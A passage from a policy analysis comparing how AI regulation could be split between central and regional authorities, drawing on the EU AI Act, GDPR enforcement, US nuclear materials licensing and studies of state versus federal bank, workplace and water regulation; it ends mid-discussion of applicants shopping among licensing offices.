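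The Omnibus sets rules for cooperation between the AI Office and national authorities. Providers report serious incidents to the AI Office, which must promptly inform the authority in the provider's home state. Before restricting a system in a national market, the AI Office must notify that country's authority. It can also ask national officials to carry out inspections on its behalf.

A national authority that suspects a breach by a company that the AI Office supervises can send the Office a reasoned request to act. The Office then has four months to agree to act or explain why it won't. If the national authority finds the explanation unconvincing, it still can't take over the case.

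When an AI system under the AI Office's exclusive control needs an outside assessment before sale, the Office is responsible for the assessment but must entrust the work to notified bodies, the independent assessors that member states have approved. If a body performs badly, the Commission can withdraw the delegation with immediate effect, but it has no similar power over a member state that performs badly.

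The Commission also argued that centralising would require fewer staff. In the 2025 answers published by the Council of the EU, it estimated that its new role would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of them redeployed, while national authorities would need 117 in total to do the same work. Some saving is plausible, because 27 authorities would otherwise each need people who understood the same few products. But the estimate came from the institution asking for the powers, and it predates the final list of exceptions. The AI Office, which had 36 people evaluating models in July, could also become a bottleneck. The European Parliament and Council required "adequate resources" for it without fixing a number.

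### How the GDPR handles a cross-border case

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), divides work between national regulators in another way. National data protection authorities enforce the law. If a company operates in several member states, the authority in the state where it has its main EU establishment takes the lead. This "one-stop shop" is meant to keep the company from facing separate investigations in each of those states.

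If a Dutch user complains about Meta, whose European headquarters is in Dublin, the Dutch authority sends the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which investigates and writes a draft decision. The other authorities concerned then have four weeks to object. If the Irish authority accepts an objection, it revises the draft. If it rejects the objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, which is made up of the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor. The Board normally decides by a two-thirds majority. Its decision binds the Irish authority, which then issues the final ruling.

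This Board has greatly changed outcomes when regulators disagreed about how to apply the same law to the same facts. In a case about WhatsApp's transparency, the Irish authority proposed a fine of €30–50 million. Other authorities objected, the Board told it to reconsider, and the final fine, in 2021, was €225 million. In a 2023 case about Meta's transfers of data to the United States, the Irish draft contained no fine. The Board required one, and it came to €1.2 billion.

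Delay is harder to correct because other authorities can't object until there is a draft decision. The WhatsApp inquiry began in December 2018 and took more than two and a half years, and the Meta inquiry took nearly three. Other authorities can take urgent temporary measures in their own countries, but these last no more than three months. China's second review also has difficulty correcting delay.

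Critics have focused on Ireland because many large technology companies have their European headquarters there. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, claimed that 98 percent of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved, a figure the Irish authority disputed. More broadly, critics say that a company can in effect choose its lead regulator by choosing where to put its headquarters, and that a small country may be reluctant to punish firms that employ many people and pay a lot of tax there.

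Defenders reply that investigations of this size are slow anywhere, because companies have a right to be heard and will challenge a careless decision in court. A single lead authority also builds knowledge of the companies it supervises. Ireland has imposed some of the largest privacy fines in Europe, including €530 million against TikTok in 2025.

The argument about fair procedure is reasonable, but the fines are weaker evidence of the lead authority's strictness than they seem, because the Board's intervention produced all of the €1.2 billion fine and much of the WhatsApp fine. They do show that the system as a whole can be strict.

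The EU adopted new procedural rules in late 2025 to address the delays, and they apply from April 2027. A lead authority will normally have 15 months to prepare its draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases, and a simpler procedure will have a 12-month limit. The lead authority must also send the other authorities an early summary of the main issues, so that they can disagree before it has spent years investigating. Common rules will determine which complaints are admissible. The privacy group noyb, which has brought many cross-border complaints, argued during the negotiations that the extra steps could make ordinary cases slower. The deadlines should still help with the worst delays, though they don't give the lead authority more investigators.

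### Why the AI Act has no lead authority

For the AI systems that states supervise, the AI Act lets any market surveillance authority investigate a risky system in its own market, and the provider's home authority does not control the case. If the provider fails to fix a problem, the investigating authority can restrict or withdraw the system in that market, and it must tell the Commission and the other states. If nobody objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other states must also take appropriate restrictive measures. If somebody objects, the Commission has six months to decide whether the measure is justified. Both periods are shorter for banned uses.

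This makes it much harder for a lenient home state to protect a company, because a Danish authority can start a case without Ireland's permission. But one overly strict authority could also start a case that keeps a harmless product off the market across the EU. The other states and the Commission can stop that only if they have staff who read the notice and understand the system well enough to object within three months.

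The Omnibus mostly removes the largest AI developers' choice of national regulator. OpenAI can't get a more lenient supervisor for its own chatbot by moving its European headquarters, because the AI Office supervises the chatbot wherever the company is based. Experience with the GDPR suggests that it is sensible to centralise supervision of these developers. A smaller firm that builds on OpenAI's model still comes under national authorities. The procedure for resolving disagreements between those authorities will have few cases to handle until the high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

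## How do US states license radioactive materials under national rules?

American states have licensed radioactive materials under national rules since 1962, far longer than any AI regime has existed. The states issue full licences, so a hospital that wants a radioactive source to treat cancer, or a contractor that wants one to check welds, needs approval before acquiring it.

The national regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency led by a panel of commissioners. An Agreement State is a state that has taken over part of the NRC's licensing work by signing an agreement with it. On 17 March 2026 these states held 14,916 of the country's 16,740 specific licences, or 89 percent, according to NRC's *Results of the Annual Count of Active Radioactive Material Licenses* (2026). (A specific licence goes to a named organisation after a review of its application.)

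There were 39 Agreement States in March 2025. Connecticut became the 40th that September, and Indiana became the 41st a year later, as WBAA's *Indiana will oversee some radioactive materials under new federal agreement* (2026) reports. Indiana's agreement covers 213 licences and raises the states' share of licences to about 90 percent. The NRC still licenses radioactive materials in the other nine states.

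Workloads vary widely between states. In March, California had 1,563 licences, Florida had 1,533 and Vermont had 29. Even Vermont's office probably gets more practice than most states would get from licensing frontier AI models, if states received less than one application a year on average.

### What the states took over

Congress created the programme in 1959 by adding section 274 to the Atomic Energy Act. *Title 42* of the U.S. Code authorises the NRC to sign an agreement with a state's governor and "discontinue" its own authority over certain materials in that state. The state then writes its own regulations and issues its own licences, which goes further than ordinary delegated administration. A state's approval takes effect without the NRC's consent because there is no second review like China's.

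States can take over licensing for three groups of material: byproduct materials, which mostly come from reactors and particle accelerators; source materials, meaning uranium and thorium; and amounts of plutonium or enriched uranium too small to sustain a chain reaction. A state doesn't have to take over all three. In March, Wyoming oversaw only 14 licences, while the NRC oversaw 70 there. The state signed an amended agreement in April, according to the NRC's *Agreement State Communications for 2026* (2026).

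The NRC keeps several things in every state:

- nuclear reactors and the facilities that make or process their fuel
- imports and exports of nuclear material
- disposal at sea, and any other disposal it considers too hazardous to leave to a state
- measures to protect national defence and security.

The NRC also licenses federal agencies and covers most Native American reservations and military bases. That is why Texas, an Agreement State since the 1960s, still had 40 NRC licences in March.

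Congress kept national control of the few sites where an accident could affect the whole country, and allowed states to license thousands of routine users. The EU has divided AI supervision similarly, overseeing general-purpose models centrally and leaving most uses to member states.

States also started with an advantage. Many already regulated X-ray machines and naturally occurring radioactive materials, as NRC's *Backgrounder on Agreement States* explains, so they had people with the right training before they signed anything. Few state governments have a comparable group of people who can evaluate AI models. (Indiana's governor also expected faster permits and lower fees.)

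### How a state joins

The governor begins with a letter of intent. The state then sends the NRC its laws, regulations, procedures, staff qualifications and a draft agreement. After NRC staff review these, the governor certifies that the state's programme is adequate and formally requests the transfer. The NRC publishes the proposed agreement for public comment once a week for four weeks. If the commissioners approve the final version, the NRC's chair and the governor sign it.

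A state's programme must be adequate to protect public health and safety and compatible with the NRC's own programme. NRC staff apply 28 criteria, including inspectors' education and fair treatment of applicants.

NRC's *State of Connecticut* (2025) illustrates what a small programme needs. Connecticut planned to regulate 104 licences with the equivalent of four full-time professional staff. Its supervisors each had at least 30 years' experience in radiation protection, and its staff had joined NRC inspectors on visits and trained at an NRC regional office. The state adopted the relevant federal regulations by reference instead of writing its own. Existing NRC licences would become Connecticut licences on the first day, so hospitals would not have to reapply.

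Joining is slow. Indiana's legislature authorised an agreement in 2022, the state published its final radiation rules in November 2025, and its agreement took effect in September 2026. The NRC kept licensing in Indiana until the day of the transfer, so there was no gap in regulation.

The EU's AI Act instead gave member states their duties on fixed dates, whether or not they had appointed an authority, and most were more than a year late. A national AI licensing scheme could follow the American order and transfer work only to states that were ready. The drawback is that the national agency would need the capacity to cover the whole country from the start, including any states that never volunteered.

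### Which rules must match

The NRC doesn't require state regulations to match its own in every respect. It assigns each federal rule to one of the six categories defined in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

| Category | What it covers | What the state must do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Basic radiation standards and scientific definitions | Adopt an essentially identical rule |
| B | Activities with direct and significant effects across state lines | Adopt an essentially identical rule |
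| C | Other rules where differences could cause conflicts, duplication or gaps | Meet the essential objectives, with freedom to be stricter |
| Health and Safety | Rules that matter for safety but not for national uniformity | Meet the essential objectives |
| D | Everything else within the states' reach | Nothing |
| NRC | Subjects reserved to the NRC, such as reactor licensing | Stay out |

Training requirements for medical physicists, who check radiation doses in hospitals, are in category B, so a state's version must be "essentially identical" to the NRC's. *How to Submit a Regulation Review Package and Incorporation by Reference (IBR)* (Bolger, 2025) uses them as an example of what states can change. A state can number the paragraphs differently and name its own department as well as the NRC, but it can't require different qualifications. This makes sense because medical physicists may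 move between states or work in several.

States normally have three years to adopt a new federal regulation and six months for other material, such as inspection procedures and pre-licensing checklists. A state that can't amend its regulations quickly can write the new requirement into individual licences. It can also adopt the federal text "as may be amended from time to time", so that its rules follow later changes. The NRC encourages adoption by reference, but Bolger warns against substituting terms carelessly. For example, some states call their radiation agency "the Department", which in parts of the federal text means the Department of Energy.

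Three years would be far too long for tests of AI models, since developers could release several generations in that time. Six months is more realistic, which is a reason to put the tests in guidance that states must follow and keep the regulation general.

States and the NRC have argued about where uniformity is necessary. Dillon (2014) reported that state officials had pressed the commissioners for more flexibility on category B. When the NRC asked for comments, it found that people interpreted the phrase that defined the category, "significant transboundary implications", in widely different ways. The NRC proposed in its *Policy Statement for the Agreement State Program* (2016) to ask only whether an activity crosses jurisdictional boundaries. It also decided that the cost of complying should not affect the choice of category. A standing committee, currently co-chaired by an NRC official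 and a Colorado official, reviews the categories assigned to new rules.

A more serious objection is that identical rules prevent a state from protecting people better than the national government does. The NRC has proposed abandoning the 50-year-old principle that exposure to radiation should be "as low as reasonably achievable", according to Associated Press' *5 states offer to accept nuclear waste* (2026). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told WBAA that Indiana could not set a stricter standard for its workers. He is right about any rule in category A or B, though category C would leave the state some room. Before joining a national scheme, a state with a strong AI law would have good reason to ask which category its main provisions would fall into.

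States can still adopt their own rules before a federal rule is final. Tennessee adopted licensing rules for fusion machines in June 2026, a few months after the NRC proposed federal ones, according to National Law Review's *Tennessee Establishes First-in-the-Nation State Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026). Tennessee may have to change its rules to match the NRC's once those are final.

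### How the NRC reviews state programmes

States can adopt matching regulations and still apply them badly, so since 1995 the NRC has checked how they are applied through the Integrated Materials Performance Evaluation Program (IMPEP). According to Kock's *NRC & Agreement States*, IMPEP followed congressional hearings in 1993. Teams of NRC and state officials visit each programme, read its files, accompany its inspectors and grade what they find. They apply the same main criteria to the NRC's own materials programme, which was scheduled for review in June 2026. Otherwise, state officials might suspect that the NRC looks for mistakes only in state programmes.

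Every programme has been graded on five indicators: staffing and training, progress with inspections, the quality of inspections, the quality of licensing, and the handling of incidents and allegations. States also get a grade for their legislation and regulations and, where relevant, for specialised work such as waste disposal. Each grade is satisfactory, satisfactory but needs improvement, or unsatisfactory. A board of senior NRC managers and one state programme manager considers the results, and its chair makes the final decision.

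The NRC's *Texas Draft IMPEP Report* (2026) describes a review of a large state's programme. A team from the NRC, Kansas, Kentucky and Louisiana examined 41 inspection reports and accompanied seven inspectors. It found that Texas had left a required course out of its staff training, and the state corrected this before the team left. Over four years the Texas programme lost 23 staff and gained 19, but the team still proposed a satisfactory grade for staffing and for the other eight indicators it reviewed.

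The grading involves judgement. To be graded satisfactory, a state should have fewer than 10 percent of its important inspections overdue. The draft put Texas at 10 percent and described this as below the limit. Its figures could put Texas on either side of the limit, because the state carried out 85 of 1,109 inspections late, or about 8 percent, but adding the 38 that were still overdue would bring the total to nearly 11 percent.

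The NRC's response to a poor review depends on how serious the problems are. Under monitoring, the state has quarterly calls with NRC staff. Heightened oversight adds an improvement plan, regular progress reports and more frequent calls. Probation, which the commissioners must approve, keeps those requirements and makes the problem public through a press release and letters to the governor and the state's members of Congress.

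The NRC can suspend or terminate all or part of its agreement with a state after giving the state notice and a chance for a hearing. In an emergency, it can step in without a hearing if the state has failed to deal with the danger in a reasonable time, but only while the emergency lasts. The European Commission has no such power over a member state that neglects its duties under the AI Act.

But using this power on a big state would be difficult. California alone has almost as many licences as the NRC now handles nationwide, and the NRC couldn't double its caseload quickly. It has apparently never had to try. Only Idaho has given up its agreement, which it did after 22 years.

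### What happened to states that fell short

Georgia was the first state on probation. It had been under monitoring since 2008, and a later review found its inspections and incident handling unsatisfactory, according to the NRC's *Placement of the Georgia Agreement State Program on Probation* (2013). Three other indicators, including licensing, needed improvement. The NRC still judged the programme adequate overall, so probation doesn't necessarily mean the public is in immediate danger. At the end of 2013, one state was on probation, one was under heightened oversight and six were under monitoring, according to NRC figures.

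Mississippi was the second state to be placed on probation. Rogers, the programme's director, gives an unusually frank account in *Being on "NRC Probation"*. In November 2021 the previous director, the head of the materials team and two inspectors all resigned or retired. A review in February 2022 found that the programme needed improvement and was no longer compatible with the NRC's. The commissioners placed it on probation that September.

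Mississippi kept its licensing authority while it rebuilt its programme. It moved its licensing onto an NRC computer system, hired outside reviewers who worked remotely, and raised its fees by 25 percent. Filled posts in its radiation office, which also covers X-ray machines, rose from 11 in 2022 to 25 in 2025. The NRC ended the state's probation in December 2023 but continued heightened oversight (NRC, 2023). In March 2025 a review found the programme adequate and compatible with the NRC's, without reservations.

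This is a fairly good result for the oversight system, because the reviewers found a problem and the state fixed it without losing its agreement. But the recovery took three years, and Rogers doesn't consider it secure. In 2025 Mississippi still had only two fully qualified materials inspectors for more than 200 licences, and he listed the loss of one key employee among the things that could set the recovery back.

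Washington State has found it harder to recover. It went under heightened oversight after a review in April 2022 and was still under it in August 2025, when its radiation director, Jill Wood, spoke at the same conference as Rogers. The main problem was overdue inspections. Wood traced these partly to pay that was 35 percent below the norm and to turnover in a supervisor's post, which eight people held between 2018 and 2024. The state had also scheduled inspections more often than the NRC required. When experienced staff left, their replacements couldn't keep up with that schedule, and some didn't know which deadlines were federal.

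Washington State raised its radiation specialists' pay by 20 percent in July 2025, the first adjustment since 2007. Wood warned that answering the NRC's questions takes time away from inspections, and that the pressure of oversight can also drive people to leave.

Mississippi and Washington ran short of experienced staff, but neither seems to have fundamentally disagreed with the national rules. The same shortage would probably happen sooner in AI, where private employers pay even more. A national agency can order a state to write an improvement plan, but it can't make the state's legislature pay competitive salaries.

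### Longer gaps between reviews

In February 2026 the NRC cut back its reviews. Its *Implementation of Integrated Materials Performance Evaluation Program and Management Review Board Efficiencies* extends the standard interval between reviews from four years to five, and to six for programmes with consistently strong results. Teams will examine several indicators remotely, and the two inspection indicators will become one. The review board's meetings, previously public, are now closed, and the board won't meet about a programme that gets satisfactory grades throughout.

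The NRC says that the changes will reduce costs, and that states asked for the change to meetings and will speak more freely in private. It will still publish the final reports. Spending less time on programmes with a good record is reasonable in principle. States already under monitoring or heightened oversight keep their existing review intervals, and a new Agreement State gets its first review after about 18 months.

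A good record may not protect a state much against sudden departures, though. Mississippi lost four key staff in one month. A review happened to be due soon afterwards, but a state that loses its team a year after a clean review might now wait four or five years for the next one. NRC staff might notice the shortage sooner, at the meeting they hold with each state halfway between reviews, which will now normally be by video.

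Mississippi illustrates the problem. NRC's *Performance-Based Extension to Integrated Materials Performance Evaluation Program Review Cycles* schedules the state's next full review for February 2030, almost five years after the last one. That seems a long time for a programme whose director has said it is not out of the woods.

An AI programme would need more frequent checks than this, at least at first. Radiation physics changes little in five years, so an inspector's knowledge stays current, but someone who could assess an AI model in 2021 would need a lot of retraining to assess one today.

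### What the federal auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has covertly tested the licensing system several times. These tests show how offices treat applicants they should refuse, which a review of ordinary files may not reveal.

In 2007 GAO reported that the NRC had wrongly granted a licence. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes a later test in which one of three offices wrongly granted a licence and the other two refused. White, a senior health physicist at the NRC, later explained that the office at fault belonged to an Agreement State, whose staff had skipped some of the required checks on new applicants. The other two, a second Agreement State's office and an NRC regional office, had completed the checks.

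Three applications are too few to show whether state offices make more mistakes than federal ones. But they show that a common procedure isn't enough by itself, since the offices had the same required steps. Given the 2007 result, we also can't assume that a single national agency would have avoided the problem.

The NRC had the licence revoked and alerted the other Agreement States. By December 2015, all federal and state licensing and inspection staff had completed retraining. In 2019, the NRC strengthened its guidance on checking unfamiliar applicants, which satisfied one of GAO's three recommendations.

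GAO's other main concern was how licences are checked after they are issued. A supplier in one state may receive an order from a buyer licensed by another, and somebody has to confirm that the licence is genuine and covers the order. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) concluded that the NRC's verification system did not adequately protect against fraudulent licences. It recommended that the NRC require suppliers to check more licences with the responsible regulator and make licences harder to forge.

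The verification rule is still not in force. NRC staff advised against such a requirement in 2017, but the commissioners later directed them to draft one. In 2024 the commissioners split two to two over the draft, so it could not go ahead. GAO recorded no further action as of March 2026. The NRC has also postponed its work on more secure licence documents, which it now expects to finish in early 2027.

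The NRC's case for moving cautiously is less convincing now that a 2022 GAO investigation has uncovered a serious weakness. White argued in 2016 that the existing rules were adequate for the risks, and pointed out that a task force of federal agencies had found no significant gaps in security.

Some progress is possible without the rule. The NRC already runs an online licensing system that states can use, and NRC (2026) lists a joint project to bring in as many of them as possible. But participation is voluntary, and even a state with excellent licence records can't make suppliers in other states check them. Only the NRC could require that nationwide, and its commissioners have been unable to agree on it.

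## Do different agencies apply the same rules equally strictly?

Researchers have compared state and federal agencies in banking, workplace safety and water pollution on a much larger scale than GAO's test of three licensing offices. They mostly found the states more lenient, but it is less clear how much harm their leniency did.

### The same bank under two examiners

Regulators' records are hard to compare because each regulator supervises different companies. An agency that gives worse grades may be stricter, or it may supervise weaker companies. The problem is worse in American banking because banks can choose their regulators by choosing a charter. A nationally chartered bank answers to a federal agency, while a state-chartered bank answers to its state's banking department and to either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

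A 1994 law meant to reduce paperwork let researchers compare how strictly state and federal examiners grade the same banks. Under the rules that followed, the two take turns examining most state-chartered banks every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks. Both use the same scale, called CAMELS after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Grades run from 1 for a sound bank to 5 for one in severe trouble.

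*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the grades each bank received from federal examiners with those it received from state examiners. The two take turns on a schedule fixed in advance, so a bank's health doesn't affect which one examines it. The study also controlled for changes that affected all banks in the same quarter, such as a recession. It covered 45,102 examinations of 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010.

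Federal examiners gave banks grades that were about a tenth of a point worse, on average, than state examiners did. A bank's grade seldom changes, so this gap equals about a third of the typical variation in one bank's grades over time. Federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades. The paper describes this as almost twice as many as the states made, but its counts put the ratio nearer 1.6. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal decisions. The gap was widest in grades for the quality of a bank's management, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

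Banks also behaved a little differently after a federal examination. They held slightly more capital, reported more bad loans and made lower profits, while their lending grew at the same pace. Some began adjusting their accounts two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, so the measured gap in grades is probably smaller than the true one.

The gap alone can't show which examiners were right. The best evidence that state examiners were too lenient is what happened to the banks later. The more harshly federal examiners had graded a bank compared with state examiners, the more likely it was to end up in severe distress. A gap one standard deviation larger went with a 40 percent higher chance. States with larger gaps also had more bank failures. These are correlations, and the ideal number of troubled banks isn't zero, because banks have to take some risks. But the link held after accounting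 for each bank's average grade and for how much its examiners disagreed in either direction, so weak or complicated banks don't easily explain it.

The study provides little evidence on the banks that most need strict examiners, because the rotation stops once a bank is in trouble (Columbia SIPA 2026, discussion slides). Most of the banks studied were also small, with average assets of roughly $100 million in 1996.

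### Would one agency be more consistent?

Some defenders of shared bank supervision see it as a "good cop/bad cop" arrangement, according to a policy brief from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR. They argue that a strict federal examiner makes banks more willing to talk to the friendlier state examiner, and that the two together learn more than either would alone.

Agarwal and colleagues considered this unlikely because state-chartered banks had faced both kinds of examiner every year before the rotation began, so any benefit from pairing them already existed. Once the examiners started taking turns, these banks' grades improved by about 0.08 points relative to similar nationally chartered banks. The most likely reason is that the stricter examiner now came half as often. Splitting work between a strict office and a lenient one can therefore weaken supervision even if the strict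 office doesn't change its standards.

A single agency would also be inconsistent, because individual examiners differ. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) found in *Weighted Noise* that banks assigned tougher examiners raised their capital and cut lending for years. Removing examiners' discretion altogether would be a mistake, since their judgement predicted a bank's later decline better than a simple model using only hard data. Moderate limits on how examiners weighted the subjective parts of a bank's grade made the predictions more accurate and reduced disagreement.

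### Why state examiners were more lenient

*Inconsistent Regulators* found that the gap depended most on the local economy. It was about 50 percent wider when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, and falling house prices also widened it. A state official who downgrades a bank may reduce jobs and lending in the state, while a federal examiner has more reason to consider the whole banking system. This makes state examiners most lenient during downturns, when banks are most likely to need correcting.

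Skill seems to matter as well. The gap was narrower in states that spent more of their budgets on training and had more experienced examiners. Neither the number of examiners per bank nor the size of the budget relative to the assets supervised made a clear difference. These results are statistically weaker than the one for unemployment, but they fit the experience of Mississippi and Washington, whose radiation programmes got into trouble after experienced staff left.

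There was no evidence that corruption explained the gap, which wasn't wider in states with more corruption convictions or worse rankings for integrity. There was also no support for the "revolving door" explanation, that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by one. States whose examiners often moved into finance were stricter, perhaps because banks hire the most capable examiners.

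This doesn't fully rule out influence by the banks. State examiners were especially lenient towards larger banks, which pay larger fees to the state. The paper acknowledges that this could reflect the fees, the number of local jobs at stake or the difficulty of understanding a big bank. The gap was also wider for privately held banks than for publicly traded ones. Owners of privately held banks are more likely to live in the state, but less public information is available about these banks, so the cause is again unclear.

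### Lighter penalties and workplace injuries

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety law in 29 states, according to the Economic Policy Institute. The other 21 inspect private employers themselves under federal monitoring, and their programmes must be "at least as effective" as OSHA's.

Morantz's *Has Devolution Injured American Workers?* compares the two groups in the construction industry. The inspection figures in the table cover the largest fifth of firms by revenue, from 1987 to 1993. The injury and death figures cover firms of all sizes and run to 1998.

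| Measure | Federal enforcement | State enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a firm is inspected in a given year | 35% | 42% |
| Serious violations cited per inspection | 1.02 | 0.46 |
| Fine collected per worker, per inspection (1987 dollars) | $71 | $20 |
| Injuries causing lost or restricted work, per 100,000 hours | 2.74 | 3.28 |
| Deaths per 100,000 workers | 17.9 | 15.1 |

State inspectors visited building sites more often than federal inspectors did, but cited builders less and fined them much less. The sites they visited may have been safer, so Morantz also compared inspections that had found similar violations. State programmes were still 15 to 18 percentage points less likely to collect a fine, and the fines they collected were roughly a quarter to a third smaller.

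The effect on workers is harder to judge. After Morantz adjusted for factors including firm size, type of work and differences in state insurance systems, the more serious non-fatal injuries were about 7 to 15 percent more common under state enforcement. But deaths, excluding vehicle accidents, were about 14 to 18 percent less common.

One possible explanation is that firms facing strict federal inspectors report fewer of their injuries. Deaths are much harder to hide, so the death figures would then be the better guide, and by that measure the state programmes do well. Morantz also suggests that the two styles of enforcement may prevent different accidents. State inspectors returned to the same sites more often, which may help them control the most dangerous contractors, while larger fines may do more to prevent routine injuries. The data couldn't show which explanation is right.

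These findings also don't link the lighter fines to the extra injuries. Morantz measured the fines at large firms and found no significant difference in injury rates among firms with at least 40 employees. The extra injuries were at smaller firms, for which the study has no penalty data.

Another difficulty is that states chose whether to run their own programmes, whereas bank examiners were assigned by a schedule. States might have opted out of the federal system because they wanted weak enforcement. Morantz found little sign of this in interviews with state officials, and many of the states that opted out had been early leaders in workplace safety. John Charles Bradbury's earlier study, which Morantz cites, also found lower death rates in states with their own programmes, so the result for deaths is probably not a fluke of one dataset.

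A state's programme can be bad even when the average across states is good. In 1991 a fire at a chicken-processing plant in North Carolina killed 25 workers. OSHA then enforced workplace safety law there alongside the state until the state had corrected the deficiencies in its programme.

Federal enforcement also varies over time. Khafagy (2026), in *One Year After Trump Vowed to Make America Great Again*, reports that Good Jobs First, a group that campaigns for corporate accountability, found a significant drop in federal enforcement of wage and safety rules under the second Trump administration. A state programme that seemed lenient compared with OSHA in 1990 might therefore seem strict compared with OSHA today.

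### Rivers downstream of a state border

Water permits are a better guide than building-site inspections to what happens when an office's mistakes harm people in other states. River pollution can flow into the next state, while building-site accidents mostly hurt people in the state that inspects the site.

Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, factories and sewage works need a permit that limits what they discharge. The federal government sets the underlying standards, and its Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) either issues the permits or authorises a state to do so. Authorised states therefore run a licensing system under national rules.

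Those rules give agencies a lot of discretion. Sigman and Traub cite a 1996 GAO review which found that the amount of pollution permits allowed varied more than tenfold among facilities of similar size. Arkansas refused to apply some federal limits to municipal sewage works. The EPA's regional office could have taken the programme back from the state but called this "an unrealistic option".

States took over their permits at different times. *Transboundary spillovers and decentralization of environmental policies* (Sigman, 2005) uses these differences in timing to compare water quality at the same river monitoring station before and after the state upstream took over. It covers 501 stations from 1973 to 1995 and measures quality with an index of five common pollutants or indicators of pollution, including nitrogen and bacteria from sewage.

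Water quality was 4 percent lower downstream of states that issued their own pollution permits, but it showed no clear change within those states. Economists call this free riding, because a state saves its factories and taxpayers the cost of cleaner water while its neighbour gets much of the pollution.

The 4 percent figure is somewhat uncertain because it relies on summer measurements. With measurements from the whole year, the effect falls to 2 percent and could be due to chance. Sigman also found no fall in water quality on the states' own side of the border, where one might be expected if states were favouring polluters near it. This could be because the polluters are concentrated in the last few miles before the border, but a test gave that explanation little support.

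Sigman estimated the downstream environmental damage at $17 million in 1983, which is fairly small next to the whole Act's estimated benefits of $11 billion a year. The figure leaves out what downstream states spent on extra treatment, so the true cost was higher. Sigman did not conclude that the EPA should take the permits back. National standards already existed and hadn't prevented free riding, and the benefits of local knowledge could easily exceed $17 million. Another option would be to keep state permits but charge states for the harm they cause their neighbours.

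### A race to the bottom, or a better local fit?

Critics of state enforcement have long warned of a race to the bottom, in which states weaken enforcement to attract companies and each has to match the others. Some add that companies can influence a state agency more easily than a national one, and that environmental and consumer groups have more power in national politics than in state politics.

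Supporters of local control expect local officials to adapt enforcement better to the companies and conditions in their area, because they know them. Competition between regulators may discourage unnecessary rules, and if states try different methods, others can copy the ones that work.

The water results don't look much like a race to the bottom. A state that used weak permits to attract factories should end up with dirtier rivers of its own, and Sigman found no sign of that. In *Letting States Do the Dirty Work*, Sigman even found some evidence that states took over federal environmental programmes in order to be stricter, although no single motive explained their decisions well.

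Sigman's international comparison, *Decentralization and Environmental Quality* (2007), gives some support to both sides. Sigman found that river pollution varied more between regions in federal countries than in other countries. Fitting rules to local conditions would produce this pattern, but so would neglect in some regions. In another version of the study, decentralisation was associated with higher levels of only the pollutant that travels between regions, which again suggests free riding.

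There is little evidence that states experiment and learn from one another. If state safety programmes were more inventive, they might rely more on advisory visits, where an official points out hazards without issuing fines. But in Morantz's data, both groups of states made about 1.9 such visits a year per 1,000 construction workers.

The banks that state examiners graded leniently were more likely to get into severe trouble later, which suggests that the examiners were often just postponing the problem. They also didn't bear the full losses from their mistakes, since a national fund insures depositors when a bank fails. Supporters of local control could still argue that leniency is sensible in a recession, because closing a bank does more damage when jobs are scarce. Three fields are too few to prove a general rule, but the evidence against state agencies is strongest in banking and water,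 where part of the damage fell on outsiders, and weakest in workplace safety, where most of the victims were local.

### How far the findings apply to AI

This evidence strengthens the case for letting states supervise the uses of AI but not the underlying models. If a hospital's diagnostic tool fails, most of the injured patients probably live nearby, so state officials have good reason to care. Those officials would still need proper training, and they might enforce the rules less strictly against a large local employer during a recession.

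A general-purpose model is more like a factory on a river, except that its harm doesn't fade with distance. Sigman found that states two borders upstream had no meaningful effect on water quality, because pollution diminishes as a river flows. If a model's users are spread evenly across the country, a developer's home state with 3 percent of the population will suffer about 3 percent of the harm but may keep most of the jobs and tax payments. The temptation to be lenient could therefore be much stronger than it was for water permits, and the 4 percent figure can't be used to estimate it.

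Most states, however, have no frontier developer to protect. Their officials would lose little by refusing a licence and might be blamed for granting one. The banking and construction studies can't show how such officials would behave, because every state has banks and builders. If one state could block a model nationwide, excessive strictness might be a bigger problem than leniency.

These studies also provide little evidence about how offices decide whether to grant a licence. Bank examiners and safety inspectors deal with companies that are already operating. The water study involves permits, but it measures conditions in the rivers rather than permit decisions. It is still unclear how often different offices would refuse the same application.

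An AI regulator could adapt the bank study's approach by having two offices assess the same model without seeing each other's results. This would work well for ordinary uses of AI, where there could be thousands of applications, but would be much slower for frontier models. With about 40 applications a year, the regulator would probably need several years to detect a gap as small as the one between state and federal bank examiners, and by then the models would be very different from those assessed at the start.

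## What happens when one weak office can license for the whole country?

Differences in strictness between offices do more damage when applicants can exploit them. If licences are valid nationwide and applicants can choose where to apply, the most lenient office effectively sets the national standard.

### The arithmetic of trying every office

Suppose a country has sixteen licensing offices, as many as Germany has states, and each one independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous applicant. An applicant who tries one office has a 5 percent chance of getting a licence. If the applicant tries all sixteen, the chance that every office refuses is 0.95 to the 16th power, or 44 percent, so the applicant gets a licence 56 percent of the time.

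GAO's undercover test of radioactive materials licensing followed this pattern on a small scale, since two offices refused and one issued a licence.

An independent central second review with the same error rate greatly reduces the risk, because a dangerous application then gets through only if both the office and the central reviewers make a mistake, which happens 0.25 percent of the time. Over sixteen attempts, the chance of success is about 4 percent. A shared record of refusals that bars new attempts does nearly as well without a second reviewer, bringing the chance back to 5 percent. Using both would bring it down to 0.25 percent.

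These figures hold only if the offices' mistakes are independent, meaning that an error in one office doesn't make an error in the next more likely. That is rarely quite true. If all the offices use the same test, they will all miss any danger the test misses. The middle column of the table shows the results if 4 percent of dangerous applicants would fool every reviewer, including the central ones, and all other mistakes are independent.

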